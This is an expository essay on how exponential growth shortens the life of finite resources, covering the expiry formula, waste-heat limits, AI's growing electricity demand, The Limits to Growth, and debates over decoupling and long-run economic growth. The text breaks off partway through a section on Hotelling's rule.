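A stock's static lifetime is how long it would last if yearly use never changed. If use grows by a constant percentage each year, the stock runs out much sooner, and a short formula gives the date.

### The expiry formula

Let S be the stock, D current yearly use and g the growth rate, so that yearly use after t years is De^(gt). This treats growth as continuous, but compounding once a year gives almost the same dates. Total use from now until year t is (D/g)(e^(gt) − 1). The stock runs out when this equals S, which happens at

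t = ln(1 + gS/D)/g.

If the static lifetime S/D is 1,000 years and use grows by 2% a year, gS/D is 20 and the stock lasts ln(21)/0.02, or about 152 years.

| Static lifetime (years) | Lasts at 1% growth | At 2% | At 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 69 | 55 | 36 |
| 1,000 | 240 | 152 | 79 |
| 10,000 | 462 | 265 | 124 |
| 1,000,000 | 921 | 495 | 216 |

Doubling the stock in the 1,000-year example adds only 33 years. By year 152 people are using 21 times as much as they do now, so they use up the second thousand years' worth quickly. However large the stock, doubling it never adds more than one doubling time, which is about 35 years at 2% growth. Halving the growth rate to 1% with the original stock adds 88 years.

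Halving current use has the same effect as doubling the stock. This would add 1,000 years if use then stayed constant, but only 33 if use resumed growing at 2% a year from the lower level. A single round of savings, such as more efficient engines, therefore adds much less time in a growing economy than the static lifetime suggests.

The formula also works when use falls, with g negative. For the community that cut its use by 0.5% a year, it gives the same 138 years as before.

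Energy Skeptic's blog post *Limits to Growth?* gives an extreme case. Oil use grew by about 7% a year until the 1970s. If the whole earth were a tank of oil, growth at that rate would empty it in 342 years, while constant use at the 1970 level would take more than 400 billion years.

### Stock limits and flow limits

In the 1,000-year example, half the stock remains in year 120, only 32 years before the end. The rate of use peaks when the stock runs out, then drops to zero. Real depletion is usually more gradual, because miners turn to poorer deposits and rising prices make people use less. But use still can't stay at its peak indefinitely, because each year at that level further reduces the stock.

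If a resource instead arrives as a flow of at most F units a year, growth in use has to stop when yearly use reaches F. This takes ln(F/D)/g years, where D is current yearly use and g is the growth rate. For a flow 1,000 times as large as current use, that is about 345 years at 2% growth. People can then keep using F units a year for as long as the flow continues.

This is safest with sunlight. An economy that overuses fish or groundwater depletes the source and may then have to shrink to well below the limit.

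### Waste heat and other physical ceilings

Tom Murphy applied this arithmetic to energy in *Galactic-Scale Energy* (Do the Math, 2011). American energy use had grown by about 2.9% a year since 1650. He chose a lower rate of 2.3%, because it multiplies use by ten every century, and started from world use of 12 trillion watts. At that growth rate, solar panels of 20% efficiency covering all the land on earth would meet demand for 275 years. Panels of 100% efficiency would meet it for 345 years, or 400 if they covered the oceans as well. In 1,350 years people would need the whole output of the sun, and in 2,450 years the output of every star in the galaxy.

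Fusion or some unknown source could supply more energy than sunlight, but heat would still limit how much people could use. Almost all the energy that people use ends up as heat, even when it does useful work. A moving car, for example, warms the air, its tyres and its brakes. The earth can get rid of heat only by radiating it into space, at a rate proportional to the fourth power of its absolute temperature. Warming from today's average of about 288 K (15°C) to the boiling point of water, 373 K, would multiply that radiation by (373/288)⁴, or about 2.8. To warm the earth that much, people would have to release about 1.8 times as much heat as it absorbs from the sun, or roughly 10,000 times as much energy as they use now. Energy use that grew tenfold every century would reach that level in 400 years.

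Better technology would not change this figure much. In *Exponential Economist Meets Finite Physicist*, on Do the Math, Murphy recreates a dinner conversation in which an economist asks whether people could beam the heat away. Murphy answers that lasers and radio waves are high-grade energy, while waste heat is low-grade and people can turn only a little of it back into useful energy. A higher starting point also makes little difference. According to UC San Diego, Murphy repeated the calculation in 2022 from 18 trillion watts, 50% more than before, and still got a little over 400 years. Noah Smith accepted the heat calculation on his blog Noahpinion, though he rejects Murphy's extension of the argument from energy to GDP.

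Waste heat would threaten life long before it boiled the oceans. In *Waste Heat and Habitability*, Balbi and Lingam (2024) use two lower thresholds. Rapid warming of about 6 degrees might be enough to cause a global collapse of biodiversity, and at about 42 degrees the planet could start losing its water. By their formula, if energy use grew 2.3% a year from its present level, Earth would reach the first threshold in about 270 years and the second in about 370. Waste heat is negligible today, at 0.04 watts per square metre, compared with 2.7 for the human-caused greenhouse effect.

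Balbi and Lingam also show why solar energy causes less warming. Most of the sunlight that a panel absorbs would have heated the ground anyway, so the only extra heat comes from light that the earth would otherwise have reflected. The most solar energy people could get on earth would come from perfect panels that absorbed all the sunlight reaching the planet. For that case, the formula gives warming of about 27 degrees, which would be catastrophic but well short of boiling.

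Waste heat limits how fast people can use energy, even when the energy comes from a finite stock. If people stopped increasing their energy use, waste heat would stop raising the temperature once the planet returned to thermal balance. They could then keep using energy at that rate until the fuel ran out.

The most generous limit is the entropy budget described earlier. At the present rate, human activity would take about 10³⁶ years to use up the solar system's budget and 10⁶⁰ years to use up the galaxy's. With 2% growth, the expiry formula gives about 3,900 and 6,700 years instead. The figure for the galaxy is too high, because the galaxy is about 100,000 light years across and nobody could reach most of it in that time.

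### The 67-year figure

Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, carry out similar calculations for several growth rates. They argue that artificial intelligence could raise the growth of electricity demand from 3% a year to 15%. For each limit they calculate a coefficient, which they divide by the growth rate to get the number of years. Their coefficients give these times:

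| Limit | 1% growth | 3% | 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy use equals all the sunlight reaching earth | 910 | 303 | 61 |
| Waste heat brings the surface to boiling point | 1,000 | 333 | 67 |
| Fusion uses up the deuterium in the oceans | 1,930 | 680 | 147 |
| Energy use equals the sun's whole output | 3,060 | 1,020 | 204 |
| Growth requires expansion faster than light | 4,360 | 1,343 | 237 |

Deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen that could fuel fusion reactors, is the only stock in the table. The oceans contain enough to supply the world's present energy use for about 25 billion years, but if that use grew by 3% a year, the deuterium would last less than 700 years. If it were used on earth, the heat released would bring the planet's surface to boiling point before the deuterium ran out.

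The figure of 67 years until the planet boils comes from applying 15% annual growth, the recent rate for AI's electricity demand, to all the energy the world uses. Nachtrieb and Smith put AI's share of electricity at 1.5% in 2024, and electricity makes up about a sixth of their total for energy, so AI used about 0.25% of that total. AI's energy use would have to grow 400-fold to match what the whole world uses now. At 15% a year that takes ln(400)/0.15, or about 40 years, and the 67 years start only then, so the planet would boil in about 107 years. Adding 2% growth in all other energy use barely changes the date.

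The 1.5% also seems to cover all data centres, including those that do no AI work. If AI accounted for a quarter of that 1.5%, the date would be another nine years later.

Nachtrieb and Smith avoid the mistake in their own simulation, where AI demand grows at 15% and other demand at 2% from separate starting points. The deuterium runs out in about 2200, but the simulation leaves out the heat limit, which their formula would place about 70 years earlier.

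Even with the starting point corrected, the calculation assumes that AI's energy use grows by 15% a year for more than a century, which would multiply it by about 9 million. Nachtrieb and Smith report that rate only for the last five years, and an average of 12.7% a year since 2015. If AI's energy use instead grew by 15% a year for 30 years and then by 2%, like all other energy use, it would grow 90-fold in those 30 years, but the planet would reach boiling point in about 494 years rather than 500 with 2% growth throughout. The effect of AI on this limit therefore depends almost entirely on how long its rapid growth lasts. Nachtrieb and Smith list several things that might slow that growth, including the price of electricity, more efficient computing and a shortage of training data.

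### Why a constant growth rate is a weak premise

The heat calculation has changed as growth in energy production has slowed. Balbi and Lingam quote the Soviet climatologist Mikhail Budyko, who wrote in 1969 that human heat production would be comparable to the energy coming from the sun in under 200 years. That was reasonable at the time. According to Resilience, world energy production grew by 5.4% a year from 1960 to 1972, but has averaged about 2% growth since 1973. Over fifty years, 5.4% growth multiplies a quantity by about 14, while 2% growth multiplies it by less than 3. Extending the earlier trend to 2022 would therefore have overestimated energy production about fivefold.

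An exponential curve with growth of about 7% a year fits world oil production before 1971 well. If production had followed that curve until 2100, people would have extracted about 2 quadrillion barrels, more than a thousand times the total extracted by 2022. The earth is very unlikely to contain that much recoverable oil, so production had to fall below the curve at some point. But the curve doesn't show that this would happen in the 1970s, when most of the oil burned to date was still in the ground.

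A curve in which production rises with roughly the fourth power of time fits the data before 1971 about as well as an exponential does, so those data don't show that growth was exponential. The fourth-power curve gives a total of about 70 trillion barrels by 2100. The two curves nearly agree over the decades used to fit them, but their totals by 2100 differ by a factor of almost 30.

Murphy acknowledges this weakness, calling the assumptions behind his analysis "deeply flawed" and saying that energy use probably won't need to keep growing if population stabilises. He uses the constant rate to show what follows if growth continues, so that anyone who expects 2.3% growth forever has to explain how people will live on a boiling planet. This is a good argument against unending growth in energy use on earth, but not a prediction that the planet will boil.

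### The lifetimes in *The Limits to Growth*

The best-known use of the expiry formula is in *The Limits to Growth*, the 1972 study for the Club of Rome. It lists known reserves of 19 fuels and metals, with three lifetimes for each. The first is the static lifetime, the second assumes that use grows at the expected rate, and the third assumes the same growth but five times the known reserves.

| Resource | Expected growth | Static lifetime | With growth | With growth and five times the reserves |
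|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | 4.1% | 2,300 | 111 | 150 |
| Chromium | 2.6% | 420 | 95 | 154 |
| Aluminium | 6.4% | 100 | 31 | 55 |
| Copper | 4.6% | 36 | 21 | 48 |
| Oil | 3.9% | 31 | 20 | 50 |
| Gold | 4.1% | 11 | 9 | 29 |

The book used these figures to show that static lifetimes are misleading when use is growing, but added that actual availability would also depend on ore grades, mining technology, prices, substitutes and other factors. In a more detailed model that included these factors, use of a resource like chromium rises, peaks and then falls as the metal becomes expensive, and mining practically ends after 125 years. A discovery that doubles the reserves adds only 20 years.

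Critics have often treated the table as a set of predictions. Resilience's *Revisiting The Limits to Growth* reports that a *Foreign Affairs* article said the Club of Rome had expected 550 billion barrels of oil to run out by 1990. The table lists 455 billion barrels, which would run out by 1990 only if nobody found more. The world did produce roughly that much between 1970 and 1990, but oil companies found more than enough to replace it. *A Comparison of the Limits to Growth with Thirty Years of Reality* (Turner, 2008) also rejects the popular belief that the book predicted a global collapse by 2000.

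But the book went beyond illustration. It included a warning, which did not come true, that silver, tin and uranium might be in short supply by the turn of the century, even at higher prices. It also concluded that most important non-renewable resources would be "extremely costly" within a hundred years, or by 2072, if demand kept growing exponentially. Demand for many of them has already grown more slowly than the book assumed.

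Copper shows why the lifetimes turned out too short. The book's table listed known reserves of 308 million tons. Fifty years later, known reserves were about 880 million tons, although mines had produced roughly 650 million tons in between. These two amounts add up to about 1.5 billion tons, almost exactly five times the original figure, so the book's assumption of fivefold reserves was a good guess for copper. The metal still did not run out in 48 years, as the table implied it would, mainly because mine production grew by only about 2.4% a year, roughly half the expected rate.

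Despite fifty years of mining, gold reserves also rose about fivefold, zinc reserves doubled, and lead reserves hardly changed. Mercury, listed in the book as lasting 13 years, lost much of its market because it is poisonous. Companies have little reason to look for metal that they won't need for decades, so nobody can calculate from a single year's reserves when copper will run out.

For oil, Nachtrieb and Smith use an estimate of 6.16 trillion barrels of remaining resources, which would last 173 years at the current rate of consumption. This can't be compared directly with the 31 years in the 1972 table, because resources include oil that nobody can yet extract profitably. If consumption grew 3.9% a year, as the book expected, the same resources would last only about 52 years.

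### The record of the World3 model

The book's main conclusions came from World3, a computer model in which population, industry, food, pollution and non-renewable resources all affect one another. If growth continues as before, the model economy outgrows what its resources can support and then collapses during the twenty-first century.

Turner compared the model's scenarios with data for 1970 to 2000. Herrington (2021), in *Update to limits to growth*, says that the data in Turner's comparisons fit a collapse scenario best, and repeats the comparison with newer data. This is some evidence that the model describes growth well, but weaker evidence for the collapse, because most of the scenarios stay close together until about 2020 and differ mainly after that.

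*Recalibration of limits to growth* (Nebel, Kling and colleagues, 2024) adjusted the 2005 version of the model to fit recent data. The adjusted model still showed a collapse within the coming decade, but with higher peaks that came a few years later. When the independent researcher Berndt Warm ran it, it showed a severe slump in industrial output by 2025 at the latest. Warm acknowledges in *A New Calculation of Global Trends. Are we Close to Collapse?* (2026) that no such slump occurred.

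Warm suggests that the pandemic distorted the data. He raised the model's initial resources from 1.3 trillion to 1.55 trillion tons, which made its industrial output match world motor vehicle production, and concluded that industry is now at its peak. This is a weak basis for a forecast because vehicle production is only one part of industry, and he admits that he can't yet tell from it which of three resource figures is best. The model also doesn't represent renewable energy separately, though renewables could replace some of the fuels that run short in it.

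According to Warm, industrial output peaked in 2010 in the original 1972 run, and at about 2018 in a run published a few years later. Doubling the resources delayed these peaks by only 15 and 17 years, about as expected from the expiry formula. But the repeated delays also show how hard it is to get a date from the model.

*Sustainability Risks under Lotka-Volterra Dynamics* (2025) cites studies that found World3 sensitive to small changes in its parameters and starting values. According to *The HANDY model with non-renewable resources and societal effects* (2026), World3's supporters reply that most runs end in collapse anyway. Both can be right, since the sensitivity may affect the date of collapse more than whether it happens. But the reply is weaker than it sounds, because almost any model will overshoot if its economy keeps growing, depends on a fixed stock and reacts late to shortages.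 The dispute is really about whether the world economy has these features.

### The Simon–Ehrlich wager

In 1980 Julian Simon bet the biologist Paul Ehrlich that raw materials would become cheaper. Ehrlich had warned for years that population growth would exhaust resources. He and two colleagues chose copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten, and made an imaginary purchase of $200 worth of each. Simon would pay the difference if the total price, corrected for inflation, was higher ten years later, and Ehrlich would pay it if the total was lower. The world's population grew by more than 800 million during the decade, but all five metals became cheaper. In October 1990 Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07.

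The result was evidence against the claim that a growing population must soon make metals more expensive, but the timing helped Simon. Metal prices were high in 1980, a recession followed, and an international agreement that had held up the price of tin collapsed in 1985. Economists who later tested other starting dates found that Ehrlich would have won in more than half of the ten-year periods since 1900. The investor Jeremy Grantham calculated that if the bet had run until 2011, Simon would have lost on four of the five metals.

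Ehrlich also objected that metal prices were a poor measure of what worried him most. In 1995 he and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider proposed a new bet on 15 trends, including global temperature, carbon dioxide and the area of tropical forest. Simon refused because he wanted to bet on direct measures of human welfare, such as life expectancy, rather than on physical conditions that might not affect welfare.

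Neither outcome of the bet would have shown how long the metals can last. A metal's price depends on current demand, the cost of mining and what traders expect, so copper can get cheaper for decades while the amount in the ground falls. It can also get more expensive because a few mines close, even if enough ore remains for centuries. Simon's win was good evidence against a shortage in the 1980s, but it did not support his claim that population could keep growing for billions of years.

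## Whether economic value can outgrow resource use

The limits on heat, sunlight and ore restrict how much energy and material an economy can use. They would also limit GDP if every extra dollar of output took as much energy and material as the last, but it often takes less. The dispute is about how far, and for how long, the energy and material needed per dollar can fall.

### How output can grow without more resources

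Better designs save resources. An LED lamp gives about ten times as much light per watt as an incandescent bulb, so a shop that switches to LEDs can sell the same goods while using about a tenth of the electricity for lighting. People can also spend more of their income on services that use few resources, like the extra haircuts in the earlier example.

The same materials can also be made into more valuable products. This year's phone may weigh as much as last year's but have a better camera. If statisticians judge the new phone to be worth 10% more to buyers, and the factory makes as many phones as before, they record a 10% rise in real output. Such improvements are hard to measure, and statisticians miss some of them.

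When GDP grows by 3% a year and energy use per dollar of GDP falls by 1%, total energy use still grows by about 2%. This is called relative decoupling, and it is roughly what has happened in the world economy over recent decades, according to Tom Murphy's *Limits to economic growth*, a 2022 comment in *Nature Physics*. Absolute decoupling requires energy use per dollar to fall faster than GDP grows. If GDP grows by 2% a year, energy use per dollar has to halve every 35 years just to keep total energy use constant. It would be 14% of today's amount after a century and about 0.3% after three centuries.

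Murphy doubts that efficiency can keep improving for that long. Electric motors already turn 80–90% of their electricity into motion, and LEDs are within a factor of three of the theoretical limit for white light. If LEDs improved by 1% a year, they would reach that limit in about 110 years.

But GDP per unit of energy can rise even when no device gets more efficient. Holding a meeting by video instead of flying to it saves far more fuel than any improvement in jet engines could. The limits on the efficiency of lamps and motors will end one fairly easy source of savings, but they don't cap what people can do with a given amount of energy.

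### What has happened so far

The world's economies directly used 92.1 billion tonnes of materials in 2015 and 115.1 billion in 2022, according to the UN Statistics Division's *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026*. Material use therefore rose by 25%, while world GDP grew by about 20% at market exchange rates and by a little more after adjusting for differences in the cost of living. So there was not even relative decoupling from materials in those seven years.

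Economic value has outgrown resource use more clearly over the longer term. The International Resource Panel's *Global Resources Outlook 2024* reports that yearly material use has risen about three-and-a-half-fold since 1970, from 30 billion to 106 billion tonnes, while world GDP has more than quadrupled. The UN's newer estimates are higher than the panel's, so the two sets of figures aren't strictly comparable.

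Energy shows clearer relative decoupling. The world now uses about 30% less energy per unit of output than in 2000, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA) in *State of Energy Policy 2026* (2026). But by the IEA's figures, the improvement has slowed from about 2% a year between 2010 and 2019 to 1.3% a year since then. In 2023 nearly 200 governments agreed to aim for 4% a year by 2030. If they met that target while GDP grew by 3% a year, energy use would fall by about 1% a year.

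Global energy demand rose in 2025, by 1.3% according to the IEA's *Global energy demand growth was met by diverse range of sources* (2026), or by 1.7% according to the Energy Institute's *Global electrification reaches tipping point as energy demand hits record highs* (2026). Carbon dioxide emissions grew more slowly. The IEA estimates that emissions from energy rose by 0.4%, while the Bank of Finland's research institute, BOFIT (2026), uses the Energy Institute's data and reports a rise of 1.1%.

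| | Period | Change in use or emissions | Growth in world GDP | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Materials | 2015–2022 | 25% | 20–23% | No decoupling |
| Energy | 2025 | 1.3% or 1.7% | About 3% | Relative |
| Carbon dioxide | 2025 | 0.4% or 1.1% | About 3% | Relative |

China's emissions fell in 2025 according to the IEA but rose slightly according to BOFIT. China's economy grew that year, so only the IEA's figure shows absolute decoupling. The crisis covered in the IEA's *Energy crisis disrupts global demand trends in 2026, underscoring benefits of efficiency* (2026) may have changed the trend again since then.

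National figures are harder to interpret than world totals, because a country can reduce its own use of coal and ore by importing steel instead of making it. Murphy cites a study that found much of Switzerland's apparent decoupling came from moving industry abroad. To correct for this, researchers calculate a country's material footprint, which includes all the materials extracted anywhere in the world to make what its people buy. High-income countries directly used 24.1 billion tonnes of materials in 2022, only 3.4% more than in 2015, but the UN Statistics Division puts their footprint at 29.8 billion tonnes, nearly a quarter higher.

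Researchers can count emissions in the same way, by assigning the carbon dioxide from a Chinese steelworks to the country that buys the steel. *Is Green Growth Happening?* (2023), by Jefim Vogel and Jason Hickel, found absolute decoupling even on this stricter count in 11 rich countries, whose consumption-based emissions fell between 2013 and 2019 while their GDP grew. But at the rates they achieved, those countries would take more than 220 years on average to cut their emissions by 95%.

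### Green growth and post-growth

Supporters of green growth think that policy and technology can reduce environmental damage to a safe level while GDP keeps rising. The International Resource Panel expects resource use to grow by about 60% by 2060 on present trends. It argues that sweeping policy changes could cut that growth by a third while the economy grows and people live better. Resource use would still rise by about 40%, so even this hopeful forecast shows only relative decoupling for materials as a whole.

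Post-growth researchers want rich countries to stop aiming for a higher GDP. One of them, the ecological economist Giorgos Kallis, argues in Cato Unbound's *Why Malthus’s Gospel of Growth Was, and Still Is, Wrong* that resource use has risen with GDP even in service economies such as the United States and Britain. He accepts that both countries have cut emissions while growing, but at "nowhere near the pace necessary", and he attributes part of the cut to slower GDP growth since 2008. He worries most about damage to the climate and wildlife, which could become severe long before any resource ran out.

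The two groups disagree less about the past than about how quickly the trend can change. Neither would dispute the description of decoupling growth from resource use as "an unmet challenge worldwide" in the UN Statistics Division's *Responsible consumption and production*. Post-growth researchers expect the pattern of past decades to continue. Supporters of green growth can answer that solar power was the largest source of new energy supply in 2025, a forecast that would have seemed far-fetched twenty years earlier.

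That answer is much stronger for carbon than for materials. Solar panels can replace coal, so emissions could fall almost to zero even if energy use grew as fast as GDP. Nothing can replace materials in general. People can recycle them or swap one for another, but a growing number of houses still takes a growing amount of some material. The 11 countries are therefore good evidence that an economy can grow while its emissions fall, but weak evidence that it can grow while using less of everything.

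### Murphy's price argument

Murphy asks what would happen to GDP if physical growth stopped, whether because of the heat and energy limits described earlier or for a reason that takes effect sooner. He assumes that people could keep using resources at a high, steady level, which he calls a generous assumption.

Suppose energy costs 8% of GDP when its use stops growing, and people keep spending the same amount on it, adjusted for inflation. If GDP keeps growing by 2% a year, it will be 7.2 times as large after a century, and energy's share will be 1.1%. That share will fall to 0.15% after two centuries and 0.02% after three. Murphy uses a broader example, in which half of the economy depends on physical resources, including food. If that part stays the same size while the whole economy grows tenfold every century, its share falls to 5% after 100 years and 0.5% after 200.

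Murphy finds this absurd because people can't live without food and energy. If these things were nearly free, he argues, one person could afford to buy them all and then raise the price. A scarce necessity must therefore keep some minimum share of spending, and once its share reaches that minimum, the rest of the economy can't grow either. If at least a quarter of the economy had to remain physical, an economy that began half physical could at most double in size, which would take about 30 years at the growth rate he assumes. Murphy says the one-quarter figure is arbitrary, but he expects economic growth to stop well within a century of the end of physical growth.

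The argument's two premises are that GDP can keep growing only if the share of spending on energy falls toward zero, and that the share can't fall that far. Murphy made much the same argument earlier, in his dinner dialogue with an economist. Noah Smith and the economist Robin Hanson each replied to that version by denying one of the premises.

### What Smith and Hanson deny

Smith denies that a necessity must stay expensive. He points out that the amount of air is fixed and nobody can live without it, yet it costs nothing and nobody tries to buy it all up. Anyone who tried would drive up the price he had to pay, and would probably lose money when he sold.

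He is right about the speculator, but air is a poor comparison for energy. Air is free because there is more of it than people want to breathe. Energy under a fixed cap would be nearly free only if people already had almost as much as they wanted. Otherwise, they would bid against one another for it.

Food is a better example for Smith. The average American family spent over 40% of its budget on food in 1901 and spends about 13% now, so a necessity can become a fairly small expense. But farmers now produce much more food than they did in 1901, and Murphy's argument is about a supply that can't increase.

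Hanson denies the other premise. In *Murphy on Growth Limits*, he points out that energy can keep the same share of spending forever while people keep getting better off, if well-being follows the Cobb-Douglas formula, which Solow used for machines and resources. The formula here is U = EᵃN¹⁻ᵃ, where U is well-being, E is energy, N is everything else people consume, and a is the share of income they spend on energy. If E is fixed and N grows without limit, so does U.

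For example, suppose people spend $8 on 8 units of energy and $92 on 92 haircuts. Barbers then find a way to give twice as many haircuts, while the supply of energy stays the same. People are now willing to give up more haircuts for a unit of energy, so the price of energy rises from $1 to $2 a unit. They spend $16 on energy and $184 on 184 haircuts. Energy still takes 8% of their spending, but they get twice as many haircuts.

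The example shows why Murphy was wrong to say in the dialogue that energy prices rising in proportion to the rest of the economy would produce inflation without real growth. Part of the increase from $100 to $200 is inflation, because energy costs twice as much, but the economy still grows by about 89% after correcting for inflation. Energy's share shrinks toward zero only if its price does not rise relative to other prices, as the 8% calculation assumed.

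Hanson's formula is less conclusive than it seems because it assumes that other things can substitute for energy fairly easily, with an elasticity of substitution of 1. The table shows what happens at other elasticities if energy use stays fixed, energy starts at 8% of spending, and everything else grows by 2% a year.

| Elasticity | How many times better off after 100 years | After 300 years | Energy's share of spending after 300 years |
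|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.5 | 325 | 0.4% |
| 1 | 6.2 | 236 | 8% |
| 0.5 | 4.8 | 12.1 | 97% |

When the elasticity is 0.5, people can never become more than 12.5 times as well off as they were at the start. Near that limit, more haircuts are worth almost nothing to them without more energy. Murphy's conclusion can therefore be right, but for nearly the opposite of his reason, because growth ends with energy taking almost all of people's spending. Even then, people are nearly five times as well off after a century, which is hard to reconcile with his expectation that growth would stop well before that.

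Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth over such a long period. People heat their homes less when gas is expensive, but that is little help in predicting how much energy they would give up in exchange for entertainment or medicine that doesn't yet exist.

The economist in Murphy's dialogue suggested that people might live in virtual worlds, which could keep improving while using little energy. Murphy answered that some people would refuse and want real flowers and real rain. Smith replied that a hundred people who refused would not stop the economy from growing, since everyone else's life could still improve. Hanson adds that if any fixed fraction of people could keep getting exponentially better off, the average would rise exponentially too.

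Both critics still expect growth to end. Smith thinks people will eventually have all they want, perhaps because they will learn to change their own desires. Hanson expects better designs to become increasingly hard to find. He calculates that virtual worlds improving by 4% a year would be a billion times better after 529 years. Someone who valued them accordingly would give up half the value of their current world for a one in two billion chance of getting the later one. Hanson doesn't think people can care that much about a better design.

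Murphy accepts that innovation and improvements in quality of life could continue after growth stops. Smith treats this as conceding the whole argument, because economists count an improvement as growth if people value it. That is true, but GDP includes an improvement only if people pay for it.

### Several world economies per atom

Holden Karnofsky considered a much longer period and found that 2% growth for another 8,200 years would require several economies the size of today's for every atom in the galaxy. Vinding's *The future of growth* quotes a similar calculation that Hanson made in 2009. Hanson calculated that if the economy kept doubling every fifteen years, then after 10,000 years each atom within a million light years would have to support the equivalent of 10¹⁴⁰ people at today's standard of living.

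One objection is the Adam Smith Institute's point that GDP measures value rather than materials. A reader of Karnofsky's post noted that Jeff Bezos's $200 billion fortune came to nearly $3 billion for each of his 78 organs, and said this was a strange way to work out how rich he could become.

Hanson's argument depends on there being a limited number of ways to arrange the matter in any region of space, so that people must eventually run out of better ones. In reply, the philosopher Toby Ord also said that this is a conjecture, though most people who know about it think it is probably true. He added that even if the number is finite, so that one arrangement must be the best, nobody knows how good it is or how quickly that limit rises with the size of the region. A mind a million times the size of a human one, for example, might enjoy its life far more than a million times as much. Some arrangements,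 he said, might have infinite value.

The second point weakens Hanson and Karnofsky's argument the most, because they need a limit low enough for 2% growth to reach within about 10,000 years. The existence of a best arrangement doesn't imply that the limit is that low. Ord's third point would remove the limit altogether, but he offered it only as a possibility.

In a follow-up, *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*, Karnofsky accepts that such an economy is conceivable, since one person could in principle have an experience worth 10⁷¹ times as much as everything the world now produces in a year. By his reasoning, a risk-neutral person who valued an experience that highly would accept almost certain death for a 1 in 10⁷¹ chance of having it. If there were a person for every atom in the galaxy and all of them took the gamble, probably none would win.

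Karnofsky also imagines that the best second of someone's life was worth a year of the whole world's output, and that a person could have a full year of such seconds. After about 9,150 years of 2% growth, the economy would be worth as much as one of these perfect years for every atom in the galaxy. After another 1,200 years of growth, each of those years would have to be about 20 billion times better.

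He says the argument "was never meant to be a mathematical proof", and elsewhere he agreed that it works best as an intuition pump, an example meant to show how implausible something is. He also questions why anyone should expect 2% growth for 10,000 years when the trend is only a couple of hundred years old. He thinks that if people ever learned how to arrange matter to produce the most value, they would quickly arrange it that way and growth would then stop, instead of continuing at 2% a year for millennia.

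This last argument is persuasive, but the gamble is less persuasive because it relies on GDP as a measure of how good people's lives are. Most people would get less from their second million dollars than from their first. If each doubling of income improved life by the same amount, 8,200 years of growth would bring 234 equal improvements. That would still be an extraordinary change, but nobody would have to want anything 10⁷⁰ times as much as they want things now. Karnofsky admits in a footnote that his assumption about risk is "iffy", and that people might pay enormous sums for an experience without valuing it so far above their own lives.

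### An upper limit on value

Sandberg and Manheim (2021), in *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?*, try to ground the intuition in physics, starting with economic value. Because nothing travels faster than light, people could at best spread through our own galaxy in the next 100,000 years. Growth of 2% a year for that long would multiply the world economy by 10⁸⁶⁰.

They estimate how far short of this a galaxy would fall by taking the value of all future human production at today's level, about $50 quadrillion when discounted at 2% a year, as the most that people could invest now. They then calculate the yearly return if that investment produced various implausibly rich galaxies.

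| What the galaxy becomes | Yearly return over 100,000 years |
|---|---|
| Plutonium, at its current price | 0.075% |
| People who each produce $1 million a year | 0.08% |
| People who each produce as much as today's whole world economy | 0.1% |
| People who each produce 10¹⁰⁰ dollars a year | 0.3% |

Even the last case doesn't come close to 2%. After that, the matter within reach can grow only with the cube of time, so Sandberg and Manheim conclude that economic growth must eventually become polynomial, which is slower than growth at any constant percentage.

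This conclusion depends on a limit to how much value people can get from each kilogram. Without one, output could keep rising exponentially even while the amount of matter grew slowly. The table makes such a limit seem reasonable but doesn't establish it, because the values per kilogram or person are assumed in all four cases.

The second half of the paper uses the physics of information to set a limit on economic value. Sandberg and Manheim argue that to value something, a person or machine has to be able to compare it with something else. Brains and computers are physical, and a finite region of space can store only a finite amount of information, so anyone in that region could tell apart only a finite number of levels of value.

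They apply this even to people who think that some things are infinitely better than others. Suppose someone would not give up a human life for any number of bananas, or a banana for any number of blueberries. If the world could hold at most nine of each, that person could give each blueberry 1 point, each banana 10 and each life 100. Nine bananas and nine blueberries would add up to 99, so a single life would always be worth more. A larger finite world would need larger numbers, but they would still be finite.

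This limit is far too high to affect growth on any ordinary time scale. The paper estimates that the galaxy could store a number with about 3 × 10¹³³ digits. An economy growing by 2% a year adds a digit to its size roughly every 116 years, so it would take more than 10¹³⁵ years to reach a number that long. The paper gives a strong argument that value can't grow forever in a finite region, but predictions for the next 10,000 years or so still have to rely on a judgement like Karnofsky's about how much better things could become.

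Sandberg and Manheim acknowledge that physics might be wrong in a way that allows infinite value. They think this unlikely, because new theories have more often tightened physical limits than removed them. A reader in a forum discussion of *the upper limit of value* replied that the chance of such a mistake is more than 0.1%, and that 0.1% of an infinite value is still infinite. This argument is a serious problem for anyone who makes decisions by multiplying values by their probabilities. It gives no reason to expect 2% growth, though, because the same reasoning would apply to any infinite reward, however it came about.

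An unlimited total also doesn't require growth. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) mentions the physicist Freeman Dyson's 1979 suggestion that life could have an infinite future on a finite amount of energy. He proposed that living things could think more and more slowly as the universe cooled, and sleep for longer and longer, so that their total energy use stayed below a fixed limit, like that of the community that cut its fuel use by 1% every year. They would have infinitely many thoughts in total, but fewer and fewer in each million years.

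## How fast private owners use up a finite stock

Even if capitalism could do without growth, it might still use up finite resources too quickly. Mine owners want profits in their own lifetimes, and unborn people can't pay them to leave ore in the ground. *The Economics of Exhaustible Resources* (Hotelling, 1990), a reprint of a 1931 paper, opens with the same complaint from the conservation movement, which felt that minerals and forests "are now too cheap for the good of future generations" and that people use them up selfishly and wastefully.

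Harold Hotelling, an American statistician and economist, worked out how fast a profit-seeking owner would sell a fixed stock. He found that under certain conditions competing owners would use it at the best rate for society.

### Hotelling's rule

Suppose an owner has a tonne of ore that costs nothing to extract and sells for $100 today. If the interest rate is 4%, she can sell it, put the money in a bank and have $104 next year. Waiting pays only if the ore will sell for more than that. If owners expect that it will, they will all hold ore back, which raises today's price and leaves more to sell next year. If they expect it to sell for less, they will all sell now, which lowers today's price and leaves less for next year. Owners sell in both years only if next year's price is exactly 4% higher. The same is true of every later pair of years, so the price keeps rising at the interest rate.

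When extraction costs money, the rule applies to the net price, which is the rent per unit in Hartwick's rule. If ore sells for $100 and costs $60 to extract, the net price is $40. It has to rise by 4% to $41.60, so the market price rises by only 1.6% to $101.60. Economists also call the net price the scarcity rent, because competing owners could not charge more than the cost of extraction if the ore were unlimited.

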